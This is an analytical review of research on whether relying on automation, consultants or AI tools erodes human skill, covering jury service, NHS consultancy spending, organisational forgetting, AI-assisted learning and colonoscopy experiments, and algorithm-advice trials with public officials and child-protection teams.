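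### Does serving on a jury build anything that lasts?

Tocqueville thought that juries taught Americans to govern themselves, and Mill hoped for the same effect in England. Political scientists call the idea that practice strengthens civic ability the participation hypothesis, and it is the counterpart of the atrophy argument. It is hard to test because people who volunteer for one civic activity tend to take part in others anyway.

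Jury service avoids this problem because courts summon people whether they like it or not. In *Jury Service and Electoral Participation*, Gastil, Deess and colleagues (2008) collected court records for 13,237 jurors in eight American counties and matched 8,614 of them to voting records. They compared jurors who deliberated with jurors who were seated but whose trials ended before deliberation, for example because of a settlement or a mistrial. For each person, they compared turnout before and after the trial, with a median of about five years on each side.

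Among people who had previously voted in fewer than half of elections, jurors who reached a verdict in a criminal trial later voted at a rate 4.3 percentage points higher than jurors whose trials collapsed. The difference was 6.8 points for jurors who could not agree on at least one charge. These hung juries had also deliberated longer, for nine hours on average against three and a half for juries that reached a verdict. Reserve jurors, who heard the case but did not deliberate, showed no clear gain. Neither did frequent voters or jurors in civil trials.

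These numbers are weaker evidence than they appear. Gastil and colleagues tested only for an increase and accepted a 10% risk of a false positive. If they had also tested for a decrease, the 4.3-point result would not have been significant even at that level. But they found a similar gain of 4.4 points in a separate sample from King County, Washington. An earlier pilot, *Civic Awakening in the Jury Room* (Gastil, Deess and Weiser, 2002), also found that jurors who reached a verdict voted more afterwards. A small positive effect on infrequent voters seems likely.

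Whether deliberation causes the gap in voting is less certain. Hans, Gastil and Feller (2014), in *Deliberative Democracy and the American Civil Jury*, point out that the comparison cannot show how often either group would have voted without any jury service. A collapsed trial might put people off public life, in which case part of the gap would come from the control group voting less than it otherwise would have.

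Hans and colleagues also looked again at 3,378 civil jurors. Deliberation had no overall effect on their voting, but turnout rose about five points more among jurors whose court required a unanimous verdict. The participation hypothesis predicts that this gain should be larger among jurors who deliberated, because unanimity forces them to deal with objections. But when the researchers allowed the effect of the rule to differ between jurors who deliberated and jurors who did not, their coefficients implied a gain of less than one point for those who deliberated and 22 points for those who did not. Only about 300 jurors in the analysis had not deliberated, so the 22 points may be largely noise. The unanimous juries also all came from Colorado and North Carolina, so the analysis cannot separate the effect of the rule from that of the state.

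Evidence from Spain suggests that public duty can raise turnout without deliberation. Spain chooses its poll workers by lottery and can prosecute those who fail to turn up. *Compulsory civic duty and turnout* (Artes and Jurado, 2023) surveyed 279 people who had worked at the general election of April 2019 and 1,319 who had not. The poll workers were about 8% more likely to report voting in the elections a month later. By November the difference had vanished, and their attitudes to voting and democracy had not changed at any point. Some of the jury effect could also come from a reminder of civic duty. However, the jurors' gain appeared over years of elections, and reserve jurors, who got the same reminder, did not clearly share it.

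*Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 523 registered voters spent a weekend at a Dallas hotel in September 2019, discussing five national issues in small groups and questioning experts. The researchers also surveyed 844 other voters as a control group. Republicans and Democrats moved closer together on 20 of the 26 most divisive proposals, but ten months later their opinions had largely returned to where they started. However, according to PolicyEd, after a year the participants were more likely to vote, to know which party controlled each chamber of Congress and to feel that their political views were worth hearing.

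Knowing who controls Congress is closer to deliberative skill than turnout is, but none of these researchers tested whether people had become better at weighing evidence or answering an objection, and people can vote more often without improving at either. The studies also measure what people gain from a brief experience, not what officials might lose when a long one ends. Among jurors, infrequent voters gained and regular voters did not, which fits the idea that practice matters most to people who have had little of it. In a benefits office, this pattern is most relevant to recruits. Every jury that deliberated had a real defendant in front of it, so the results do not show whether caseworkers would learn as much from practising on old claims.

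### Governments that buy their analysis

When governments hire consultants, they delegate work to people instead of software. Critics say this "hollows out" the state because agencies stop employing people who can do the analysis and then have to keep buying it. The English National Health Service has unusually good data on this because each hospital trust (a public body that runs one or more hospitals) reports its spending on consultants every year.

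In *Beyond hollowing out*, Kirkpatrick, Sturdy and colleagues (2023) followed 125 trusts over six years in which average spending on consultants almost trebled. Trusts with more managers for their size spent more on consultants, but trusts spent less if more of their managers did the kind of planning and analysis that consultants sell. The researchers found no evidence that spending on consultants reduced the number of managers, and concluded that it does not hollow out management.

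A trust short of managers may hire consultants, but a trust that hires consultants may also let managers go. To separate the effect of hiring consultants from prior weakness, the researchers estimated two equations together. One explained spending on consultants using the number of managers and other features of the trust. The other explained the number of managers using spending on consultants, local competition and the quality of care.

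The second equation's estimate is too imprecise to support their conclusion. Managers made up only 2.2% of the average trust's staff. The estimate implies that doubling spending on consultants would lower that share by about 0.6 percentage points, with a standard error of about one point, so the true effect could be a severe loss of managers or a substantial gain. The study therefore neither supports nor refutes the hollowing-out thesis. It also counts managers without testing their skills, so it would not detect whether those who stayed had lost the ability to analyse a budget.

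Much the same team found clearer signs of dependence in *The management consultancy effect* (Sturdy, Kirkpatrick and colleagues, 2022). Using four years of data on English trusts, they found that a trust that spent an extra £100,000 on consultants in one year spent about £59,000 more than otherwise expected in the next. They call this "demand inflation", but the figure implies that the effect fades. If nothing else changed, the extra spending would fall to about £35,000 in the second year and £20,000 in the third. It would grow only if each extra pound led to more than a pound of extra spending the following year.

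The habit may also reflect a lasting need. The researchers allowed for a trust's size, workload and location, but a trust with an ageing building or a difficult merger might need advice every year for reasons missing from their data. Trusts that spent more on consultants were less efficient, which could mean only that struggling trusts call for help. The researchers tested this version of the prior-weakness explanation and found evidence against it, because poor efficiency in one year did not predict higher spending in the next.

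The persistence of spending is a problem for the finding about in-house analysts. To isolate the effect of managers on spending, Kirkpatrick and colleagues used the previous year's spending as an instrument, a variable that should affect this year's spending only through its effect on managers. But the earlier study had found that last year's spending predicts this year's directly. Kirkpatrick and colleagues report that a different method, which follows changes within each trust, gave the same results, so the finding may well be right. It still needs better evidence before governments rely on it.

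Australian reviewers have mostly concluded that outsourcing is one of several causes of weak public service capability. Participants in a roundtable of the Australia and New Zealand School of Government (ANZSOG), summarised in *Building Internal Capability in Government & the Appropriate Use of Consultants*, took hollowing out seriously but also blamed stronger ministerial control and a crowded market for policy advice. The NSW Parliament's research summary *Building up NSW public service capability and driving down use of consultants* (2024) adds that public services recruited generalists and invested less systematically in training than consultancies did. A separate ANZSOG article describes consultants as a "band aid" for expertise that governments had spent decades removing. On that account, governments turned to consultants because they already lacked expertise, though relying on them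 may then have made it easier to put off rebuilding it.

Governments can reverse some of their dependence on consultants and agency workers. Since 2022 the Australian government has moved 8,700 roles from them to public servants, according to UTS's *How Australia's government is spending less on consultants* (2025). The figure does not measure how long the new staff need to become good at their jobs. Contracts can also require consultants to teach. In a case that ANZSOG describes, the Queensland Treasury Corporation set targets for passing skills to government staff as part of its consultancy projects. The evaluation was qualitative and did not measure what staff could do without help afterwards.

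### Consultants compared with software

An official can ask a consultant why she rejected an option, and ask follow-up questions until the answer makes sense. The consultant's interest in another contract may bias her answer, but she can usually reconstruct her reasoning. A risk score comes with no explanation unless someone builds one. A language model can generate reasons on request, but they may not be the ones that led to its output. An agency that relies on software may therefore find it harder to justify its decisions than one that relies on consultants.

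When consultants leave, they may take with them what they learned about the agency, whereas software stays, along with its records. But when a consultant leaves, the agency also finds out what it can no longer do. A benefits office that relies on an automated system every day doesn't find this out until the system fails or the supplier ends the contract.

Consultants and automated systems also replace different kinds of work. Hospitals mostly hire consultants for occasional projects, such as a restructuring or a financing deal, which leave managers with plenty of ordinary decisions to practise on. A system that scores all 2,000 of an office's weekly claims affects those ordinary decisions. Even a precise finding that consultants do no harm to managers would therefore be weak evidence that automated systems do no harm to caseworkers. Spending would also be a poor measure of dependence, because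 an office will renew its software licence every year whether or not its staff could manage without it.

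## Models and experiments on skill that goes unpractised

Staff who rely on an automated system every day get little practice working without it, yet their office still needs them when the system fails. Engineers faced this problem decades before public agencies did. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) described it in industrial plants where computers had taken over from human operators. Designers automate a process partly because they consider its operators unreliable, but they leave those same operators the tasks that nobody could automate, usually watching the computer and taking over when something goes wrong.

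Taking over from an automated system requires skills that come from practice. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level in a few smooth steps, while an inexperienced one overshoots and has to correct. According to Bainbridge, an experienced operator may become inexperienced again after a long time spent only monitoring. Knowledge fades too, because people recall most easily what they use often. Operators also learn how a plant behaves mainly by acting on it and seeing the result, so classroom lessons are a poor substitute. They usually have to take over when the process is behaving abnormally, which takes more skill than routine operation. Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators rarely intervene.

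She also warned that the plants of her day relied on skills their staff had learned as manual operators, and that later recruits would not have those skills. One of her remedies was to let operators control the process by hand for a short period in every shift.

*Ironies of Automation* is a short argument based on earlier studies, and Bainbridge did not measure a decline in skill herself. Only part of the argument applies to a benefits office. Caseworkers don't have to respond within seconds, so losing quick reactions doesn't matter. But a caseworker who rarely decides claims may forget that a certain hospital dates its letters by the day of discharge, and a recruit may never learn this.

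### A simple model of forgetting

A short equation can show how quickly an office might lose its skill:

S(t+1) = (1 − d) × S(t) + d × h

S is the staff's average skill at deciding claims without the system, on a scale where 1 is their skill before automation. The rate of forgetting, d, is the fraction of skill they lose in a year without practice, and h is the share of claims they decide by hand. If they decide every claim by hand, h is 1 and practice replaces exactly what they forget, but if they decide none, their skill falls towards zero.

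Suppose the software now decides 1,800 of the office's 2,000 weekly claims, so h is 0.1. If d is 0.2, skill after one year is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 0.82. It falls to 0.56 after three years and 0.47 after four. If caseworkers need a skill of at least 0.5 to spot the system's errors, their skill drops below that level in the fourth year.

Staff turnover speeds up the loss of skill. If 15% of caseworkers leave each year, the share of skill that survives the year is 0.8 × 0.85, or 0.68, so the combined rate of loss is 0.32 and the office crosses the threshold in the third year. This calculation assumes recruits arrive with a skill of 0.1. The last column of the table assumes instead that the office trains every recruit to the old standard before they use the software.

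| Years after automation | No turnover | 15% turnover, recruits start at 0.1 | 15% turnover, recruits fully trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.74 |
| 3 | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 0.47 | 0.29 | 0.62 |
| Long run | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.52 |

When the office fully trains its recruits, average skill never falls below the threshold. In the long run, it does better than an office with no turnover, because each year's recruits bring skill that the veterans have lost. Whether turnover harms the office therefore depends on how it trains replacements.

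These numbers are illustrative. Nobody has measured d for caseworkers, and the threshold of 0.5 is an assumption. The form of the equation matters even more than the numbers, because without turnover, skill always ends up equal to h, and the rate of forgetting only affects how soon. In the model, an office that decides a tenth of its claims by hand therefore ends up with a tenth of its skill, which seems too pessimistic. Two hundred claims a week still give each of the 100 caseworkers two to decide, and someone who decides two difficult claims every week for years might forget very little.

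The equation allows skill to recover, unlike Sahoo's equation for the decline of institutions. If the office went back to deciding everything by hand after four years, its skill would rise from 0.47 to 0.57 within a year.

### How fast organisations forget

Economists have tried to measure forgetting in factories, where they can see whether the cost of each ship or aircraft rises after a slow period. Linda Argote and colleagues (1990) studied the American yards that built Liberty cargo ships during the Second World War. They estimated that a yard lost about a quarter of its accumulated experience each month, so almost none would survive a year without production. Lanier Benkard (2000) estimated the loss at Lockheed's aircraft factory at about 39% a year. At Benkard's rate, the benefits office would fall below 0.5 in its second year.

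*How much did the Liberty shipbuilders forget?* (2007) found far lower rates of forgetting than earlier research had, possibly zero. It used the original records in the National Archives, which allowed it to account for changes in what the yards were building.

*Is forgetting a problem?* (Clement, 2011) describes work that also casts doubt on the aircraft result. Morris Kleiner, Jerry Nickelsburg and Adam Pilarski, two of whom had analysed costs at the manufacturer McDonnell Douglas, found that costs there and at Lockheed rose slightly around strikes and then quickly returned to normal. Supervisors and managers had taken the strikers' places on the production line, so the company kept its knowledge even if individual workers lost some skill. Much of the apparent forgetting at other times came from shortages of parts, which are common when a factory increases production after a slow period.

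If a benefits office takes twice as long to decide claims after it switches off its automated system, staff may have forgotten how to decide them, or the office may have too few people and no paper forms. Researchers would have to measure staffing and records as well as speed before concluding that staff had lost the skill.

Ambulance crews are a closer comparison than shipyards because they provide a service and researchers can follow individual workers. In *On the Determinants of Organizational Forgetting*, David and Brachet used records of trauma calls in Mississippi from 1991 to 2005 to separate the decay of paramedics' skills from the effect of people leaving. Both contributed to organizational forgetting, and turnover contributed twice as much as skill decay. Ambulance services have high turnover, so the ratio would differ elsewhere. Still, the result suggests that an office trying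 to preserve its capacity should pay at least as much attention to who leaves as to what the remaining staff forget.

The best causal evidence on gaps in practice comes from doctors in the United States military. The military assigns them to combat deployments almost at random, so those who go should be similar to those who stay. According to *Physician Learning and Forgetting*, readmission rates rose by 48% in the first two months after a surgeon returned. Surgeons regained their earlier performance within six months. Obstetricians performed more caesarean sections for up to nine months after returning, which the researchers interpret as a deeper change in clinical judgment.

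A deployment changes more than how often a doctor practises, so stress or a different kind of surgery might explain some of this. With d at 0.2, six months of full practice closes only about a tenth of the gap in the simple model, whereas the surgeons closed all of it. Experienced people seem to relearn a skill much faster than they first learned it. An office of experienced staff might recover from a long period of automation within months, but fast relearning would not help recruits who had never learned to decide claims by hand.

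### Why a manager might accept the loss

The simple model takes the hand-decided share as given. Caosun and Aral (2026), in *The Augmentation Trap*, use the same equation for skill, in continuous time, and ask how much work a rational manager would hand to AI. They let u stand for the share of work done with AI, which corresponds to 1 − h. A worker's output is then

(1 − u) × S + (α + β × S − γ × u) × u

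The first term is what the worker produces alone. In the second term, α is the part of the AI's contribution that does not depend on the worker, and β measures how much more the AI contributes when the worker is skilled. γ makes each further step of delegation less useful, because people delegate the easiest tasks first.

Suppose α, β and γ are all 1, skill adjusts at a rate of 0.3 a year and the manager discounts the future at 10% a year. The manager's best policy is then to hand over one-eighth of the work. Output immediately rises by 11%, then falls as the worker's skill declines towards 0.875. Output returns to its starting level after about seven years and eventually settles 1.6% below it.

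The manager in this example makes no mistake, because at a 10% discount rate several years of higher output are worth more than a small, lasting loss that comes later. Telling managers about skill loss would therefore not prevent it. Caosun and Aral use the term "augmentation trap" only for cases where AI leaves the worker worse off over a lifetime than they would have been without it. This cannot happen when workers freely choose how much to use AI, but it can when a manager with a shorter time horizon chooses for them. In one of their examples, a manager who expects to stay three years uses AI for 26% of the work, while a worker planning a ten-year career would choose 14%.

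Caosun and Aral show that managers delegate too much when workers value their skill for reasons the firm ignores, such as being able to change jobs. Public agencies may delegate too much for a similar reason. Claimants and courts benefit from officials who can explain and correct decisions, but a target for the number of claims decided leaves that benefit out.

The model can also produce a permanent split between experienced and inexperienced workers. If the tool helps novices much more than experts, novices use it heavily, learn little and then need it even more. In one example, workers who start below a third of their potential skill lose all their skill, while those who start above that level reach their full potential using the same tool. Caosun and Aral therefore expect the timing of AI access to matter most for junior workers.

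Their model assumes that using AI always reduces skill, so it cannot be evidence for that claim. They acknowledge that workers might gain other skills from using AI, such as evaluating its output, that could make up for the ones they lose. The model's learning rate of 0.3 is illustrative. It implies that half of a lost skill returns after 2.3 years of unaided practice, which is much slower than the recovery of the military surgeons.

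### Experiments that take the tool away

The most direct way to check that assumption is to randomly assign some people an AI tool and later test everyone without it. Surveys can't replace such a test. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes a survey by Lee and colleagues, which Hartzog and Silbey rely on, in which workers who trusted the AI more reported less critical thinking. People may think less because they trust the tool, or they may trust it on tasks that need little thought. Neither explanation would prove that they had lost an ability.

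In *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues report one of the largest experiments, with nearly a thousand high-school mathematics students. The AI sessions covered about 15% of the curriculum in each of three grades. One group could use GPT Base, which resembled ordinary ChatGPT. Another used GPT Tutor, which ran on the same model with instructions designed to protect learning. During practice, GPT Base raised students' scores by 48% and GPT Tutor by 127%.

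The researchers then tested the students without the tools. Students who had used GPT Base scored 17% lower than students who had never had AI, apparently because they had used it as a crutch. GPT Tutor largely avoided this harm, but its huge advantage during practice did not lead to a comparable advantage on the test. Scores with a tool are a poor guide to what people can do without it.

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied adults doing something closer to ordinary work. They recruited 52 programmers who used Python every week but had never used Trio, a library for writing programs that do several things at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, and half could ask an AI assistant that was able to write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without help.

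The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on a 27-point quiz. The paper reports this as 17%, although 4.15 out of 27 is closer to 15%. A difference this large would be unlikely by chance (p = 0.010). The AI group was not significantly faster on average, because some people spent up to 11 minutes composing questions to the assistant. Everyone in the AI group finished both tasks, while four of the 26 people without AI did not.

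The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. Programmers without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them, which probably taught them how. This finding is the most relevant to contestation, since a caseworker also has to notice that an answer is wrong and work out why. But the programmers were trying to learn a skill in one short session. They took the quiz straight afterwards, so the experiment cannot show how much either group would remember a year later.

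Other experiments had similar results. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) bases the main finding in its title on a series of randomised trials. A review in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) cites an OECD synthesis in which several studies found that people performed better with generative AI but had no advantage, and sometimes did worse, once they lost access. Shen and Tamkin describe two more studies in which the benefit disappeared. In one, people who had written better emails and performance reviews with AI did no better on later tasks alone. In the other, consultants without technical training could do data science with AI but not after the researchers took it away.

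The consultants had borrowed an ability they never had, so they were no worse off than before, but the students and programmers missed a chance to learn. Neither group lost a skill they had already mastered, so these experiments, like Mill's argument, apply better to recruits than to veterans.

### Evidence from endoscopy

Researchers who want to know whether experts lose skills have mostly studied doctors. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel, and an AI system can mark suspicious areas on the screen. Doctors already record how often they find growths, so researchers can compare their performance with and without the system.

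The best-known evidence of a decline comes from Budzyń and colleagues (2025), who compared colonoscopies performed without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that the data cover 1,443 unaided procedures by 19 experienced doctors. The share of procedures in which they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

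The study was observational and patients were not randomly assigned to the periods before and after, so differences in the patients or the season could explain part of the fall. The doctors may also have used AI for certain patients, leaving a different mix to be examined without it.

The detection rate also fell very quickly, by about a fifth within three months. In the simple model with d at 0.2, three months without any practice would reduce a skill by only about 5%. Detection rates don't have to move in proportion to skill, but the difference suggests that the decline came more from changed habits than from lost skill. An earlier experiment found that doctors' eyes travel less across the screen when the AI is on, and they might keep looking that way for a while when it is off.

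*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test in Norway. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers removed it. The main measure was the share of procedures in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
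|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors found more growths while the AI was on. After it was removed, neither group's detection rate differed significantly from its starting rate, once the researchers had adjusted for differences between patients. Six of the 13 doctors had lower rates at the end than at the start, five had higher rates and two had about the same.

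This is good evidence against a large and lasting loss, but a moderate loss remains possible. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28% to roughly 23%, nearly as large as the one in Poland. The less experienced doctors were still learning, and their first and last phases were about 17 months apart on average, so ordinary experience could have hidden some damage from the AI. Three of these less experienced doctors also performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. Pedersen and colleagues had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, which would have helped to separate the effects of AI from those of experience.

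Both studies could be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the decline may disappear once the tool is gone. A benefits office that gives most claims to software and keeps some for caseworkers resembles the Polish centres, and one that has to switch its system off entirely resembles the Norwegian trial. If Pedersen and colleagues are right, caseworkers in the first office might decide claims less well while the system is running, even if they would do well without it.

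Doctors may also change in ways that detection rates miss. Caosun and Aral cite a year-long study of cancer specialists by Ehsan and colleagues, in which productivity rose early on but expert judgment gradually dulled, an effect the researchers call "intuition rust". *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026) describes the early gains as concealing this decline. If that is typical, an agency could not rely on its staff to report that they were losing skill.

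### People who learn from the tool

Using an AI tool can leave workers better at their jobs even when the tool is unavailable. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied more than 5,000 customer-support agents, some of whom had an AI tool that suggested replies. Agents with the tool resolved about 15% more problems on average, and the least experienced gained most. When the tool broke down, agents who had used it still worked faster than they had before its introduction, and those who had used it longer kept more of the gain.

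Outages are a useful natural test because neither agents nor managers choose when they happen. The tool had probably picked up patterns from the company's most successful conversations, so its suggestions showed novices how skilled colleagues dealt with a complaint. The agents also saw at once whether a customer was satisfied. But the main result concerns speed and routine problems, and an agent could become faster without getting better at recognising a bad suggestion.

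Evidence from medicine is similar. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI later did better in independent work than doctors who had trained without it. The study is retrospective and covers only six doctors, so one or two unusually good trainees could have produced the difference. Pedersen and colleagues also discuss a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which doctors' unaided detection rates did not decline after they began using AI. Doctors with high detection rates kept improving, although they might have done so anyway.

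Research on calculators provides further evidence that tools do not always weaken their users' skills. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites two meta-analyses, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, which found that calculators improved students' calculation and problem-solving skills. But students using a calculator still decide what to calculate, whereas a language model can make that decision for them. The findings are therefore more reassuring about a caseworker who uses software to add up a claimant's income than about one who asks it whether the claimant had a good reason to miss an appointment.

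### Which designs lead to learning

How people use a tool seems to matter more than whether they use it. Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of nearly all the programmers in their experiment and sorted those who had AI into six patterns of use.

| How the programmer used AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
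| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

Programmers who asked the AI only about concepts ran into many errors and fixed them themselves. They took two and a half minutes longer than those who delegated everything to it, but scored 26 percentage points higher. Those who repeatedly asked the AI to fix errors took the longest and learned the least.

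The groups are tiny, and the programmers chose their own approach. More curious or capable people may have asked better questions and would have learned more anyway. The mathematics experiment is stronger on this point because the researchers assigned each group its tutor. Both tutors used the same model, so the harm from GPT Base must have come from the way it helped.

People seem to learn when they still have to do part of the reasoning and then find out whether they were right. Support agents had to choose a reply and saw how the customer reacted. Students with GPT Base could get an answer without working it out. A doctor who overlooks a growth usually learns nothing from the mistake, because no one points it out. Most caseworkers likewise hear about a wrong refusal only if the claimant appeals and someone passes on the result.

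The simple model is also weakest here, because it counts a claim as practice only if the caseworker decides it without seeing the system's output. A caseworker who reads the whole file and forms a view before looking at the recommendation adds nothing to h, the share of claims decided by hand, even though she has practised almost everything she would need without the system. Another caseworker might decide a tenth of her claims by hand but spend only three minutes on each, and the model would still count them all as practice. The hand-decided share is easy to count, but it needs to be paired with a measure of effort.

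Work done without AI may be hard to count. In one of their pilot studies, Shen and Tamkin found that 35% of the programmers who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. In another, about a quarter did so despite explicit warnings. Caseworkers under pressure to meet a target might also consult a chatbot about claims that the office records as decided by hand.

### From individuals to the institution

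An office can catch more errors even as its caseworkers lose skill, so a precise measure of how much each caseworker forgets is not enough to predict how the office will perform. Suppose a caseworker used to notice 80% of the claims in which the dates don't match and now notices 60%. If the office adds a second reader who also notices 60%, and the two make independent mistakes, both miss the problem in 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%, of such claims. The office now catches 84% of them, slightly more than before.

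That calculation fails if both readers rely on the same summary from the system, so the second reader has to look at the original file.

An institution can also keep a skill in a small group. The aircraft makers kept production going during strikes because supervisors knew how to do the strikers' work. A benefits office might keep a team of ten who decide difficult claims by hand and would train the others if the system failed. The office's average skill would look poor, but it could recover quickly. The team would be a weak safeguard if its members were all close to retirement, or if nobody else in the office knew enough to send them the right claims.

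An office can lose skill even if every current caseworker keeps hers, because it may stop hiring and training people to replace them. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) extends the Augmentation Trap from one worker to successive generations of staff. In its model, the manager who introduces AI gets the savings, and the organisation later lacks people who can adapt to something new. Every version of the model includes savings on wages, so the accounts would look healthy even if the organisation had stopped training successors.

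Only the comparison between new recruits and earlier ones could reveal this problem, and that comparison would also test Mill's premise. A test of today's caseworkers would miss the problem too, because they would all pass.

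## Experiments and field trials with public officials

The experiments with students, programmers and doctors measured what people could do after a tool was taken away. Research on public officials has mostly examined whether officials keep reasoning for themselves while an algorithm advises them. If they do, they are still practising the skills they would need without it.

### Advice from a computer and advice from consultants

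Alon-Barkat and Busuioc ran three experiments in the Netherlands in 2020 and 2021. Participants imagined sitting on the board of a secondary school that had hired three teachers for a trial period and could keep only two. For each teacher, they saw a short written assessment by a personnel officer and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted her performance. The researchers told some participants that a machine-learning algorithm had produced the scores and told the others that consultants had. They told everyone that the scores were 95% accurate. They also made the two kinds of evidence conflict by never giving the lowest score to the teacher with the worst written assessment.

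Anyone who dismissed the teacher with the lowest score had followed the score against the written evidence. Few people did.

| Participants | Followed the algorithm's score | Followed the consultants' score |
|---|---|---|
| 605 citizens, February 2020 | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| 904 citizens, March 2020 | 10.8% | 9.5% |
| 1,345 civil servants, February 2021 | 4.8% | 8.6% |

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested whether Dutch citizens and civil servants making a school board decision were more likely to follow advice from an algorithm than from human consultants. Citizens were suitable participants because Dutch school boards include parents and other volunteers. The citizens followed the two kinds of advice at slightly different rates, but the differences could easily be chance, so the study found no general automation bias. The civil servants were significantly less likely to follow the algorithm than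 to follow the consultants. A month before they took part, the Dutch government had resigned over the childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly accused families of fraud after an algorithm had used nationality to pick out risky claims. Among the 498 civil servants who had not known that public bodies use algorithms, the difference was small enough to be chance, which suggests that the scandal had made the others wary.

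Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also tested for "selective adherence", the tendency to follow advice when it fits a stereotype. They gave the lowest-scoring teacher either a typical Dutch surname or a Moroccan one. Among citizens, 12.3% dismissed her when she had the Moroccan name and 8.6% when she had the Dutch one. This evidence is weak because the difference is significant only when testing in the expected direction (p = 0.042, against 0.083 when testing in both directions). The gap was no larger for the algorithm than for the consultants. Civil servants dismissed the teacher less often when she had the Moroccan name (5.0%, against 8.3% with the Dutch one). They may have learned from the scandal, or wanted to look fair in a survey from a panel with links to the government.

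These results are good evidence that people do not prefer a number merely because a computer produced it. They are weaker evidence about automation bias in an office, because that bias includes failing to look for contrary evidence. The researchers printed the contrary evidence beside the score, whereas a caseworker has to open the file to find evidence such as a hospital letter. Each participant also made only one decision, so nobody could get used to a system that was usually right. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc warn that deference could increase with such experience.

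The European Commission's Joint Research Centre has since run an experiment on whether human overseers stop an AI system from discriminating. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from an AI system. Some received recommendations from a system that discriminated, and others from one programmed to be fair. Gaudeul and colleagues report that the professionals followed the advice in 55% of cases, whether or not the system was biased.

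The Commission has described this result in two ways. EU Policy Lab (2024) wrote that overseers "largely ignored AI advice", while EU Policy Lab (2025) stressed that they were just as likely to follow a discriminatory system as a fair one. These descriptions can both be right, because someone choosing between two applicants without looking at the advice will still agree with it about half the time. Agreement did not fall when the advice was discriminatory, which is the important finding for oversight. The fair system reduced gender bias, but the professionals' own prejudices continued to affect their decisions.

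A person who sees one recommendation at a time can hardly detect discrimination, because it appears only in the pattern across many cases. An agency that relies on caseworkers to catch it therefore also needs someone to compare hundreds of decisions. The professionals in this experiment worked for companies, and officials might behave differently, but they would face the same difficulty.

### Child protection teams with and without a risk score

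The most informative trials come from American child protection agencies, which must decide within minutes which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) describes a randomised trial in a large Colorado county. A research review by the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) identifies it as Larimer County. Each weekday morning, teams of about five, drawn from a pool of about 170 workers, meet there to review the latest reports, known as referrals. One member looks up the family's history while another takes notes, and the team talks until everyone agrees. They send an investigator in about 30% of cases.

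The county gave the teams a tool that scores each child from 1 to 20. The score estimates how likely the agency is to place the child in foster care within two years. A score of 15 corresponds to a 14% chance, and a score of 20 to a 48% chance. The tool calculates the score from several hundred items in past records, nearly all of which the team could look up themselves. The workers knew that it uses nothing from the new allegation. A child with no history could therefore get a low score even if a caller had reported clear sexual abuse, which state law requires the agency to investigate.

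For 17 months from November 2020, Grimon and Mills randomly assigned whether teams could see a family's score. The trial covered 4,681 children on 2,832 referrals. Teams did not have to use the score, but they wrote it in their notes in at least 73% of the cases where they could see it. To measure what happened to the children, Grimon and Mills used statewide hospital records, which do not depend on the agency's judgment.

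Children whose teams had access to the score later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries (p = 0.068). An index combining six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046), and the share of children in the worst 1% of the index fell by 60%. Grimon and Mills had chosen the six measures in advance, but they had not planned how to combine them or the analysis of the worst 1%. The p-values for injuries and for the index are both close to the usual significance threshold of 0.05. All six measures moved in the same direction, so a real benefit seems likely, but its size is uncertain.

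The teams seem to have achieved this by choosing better among children with similar scores. They were not obeying the score, since they investigated as many children as before and were no more likely to investigate those with high scores. Investigators found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited when the team had seen a score, compared with 6% when it had not. Children whom the teams decided not to investigate also came to less harm afterwards if the team had seen a score.

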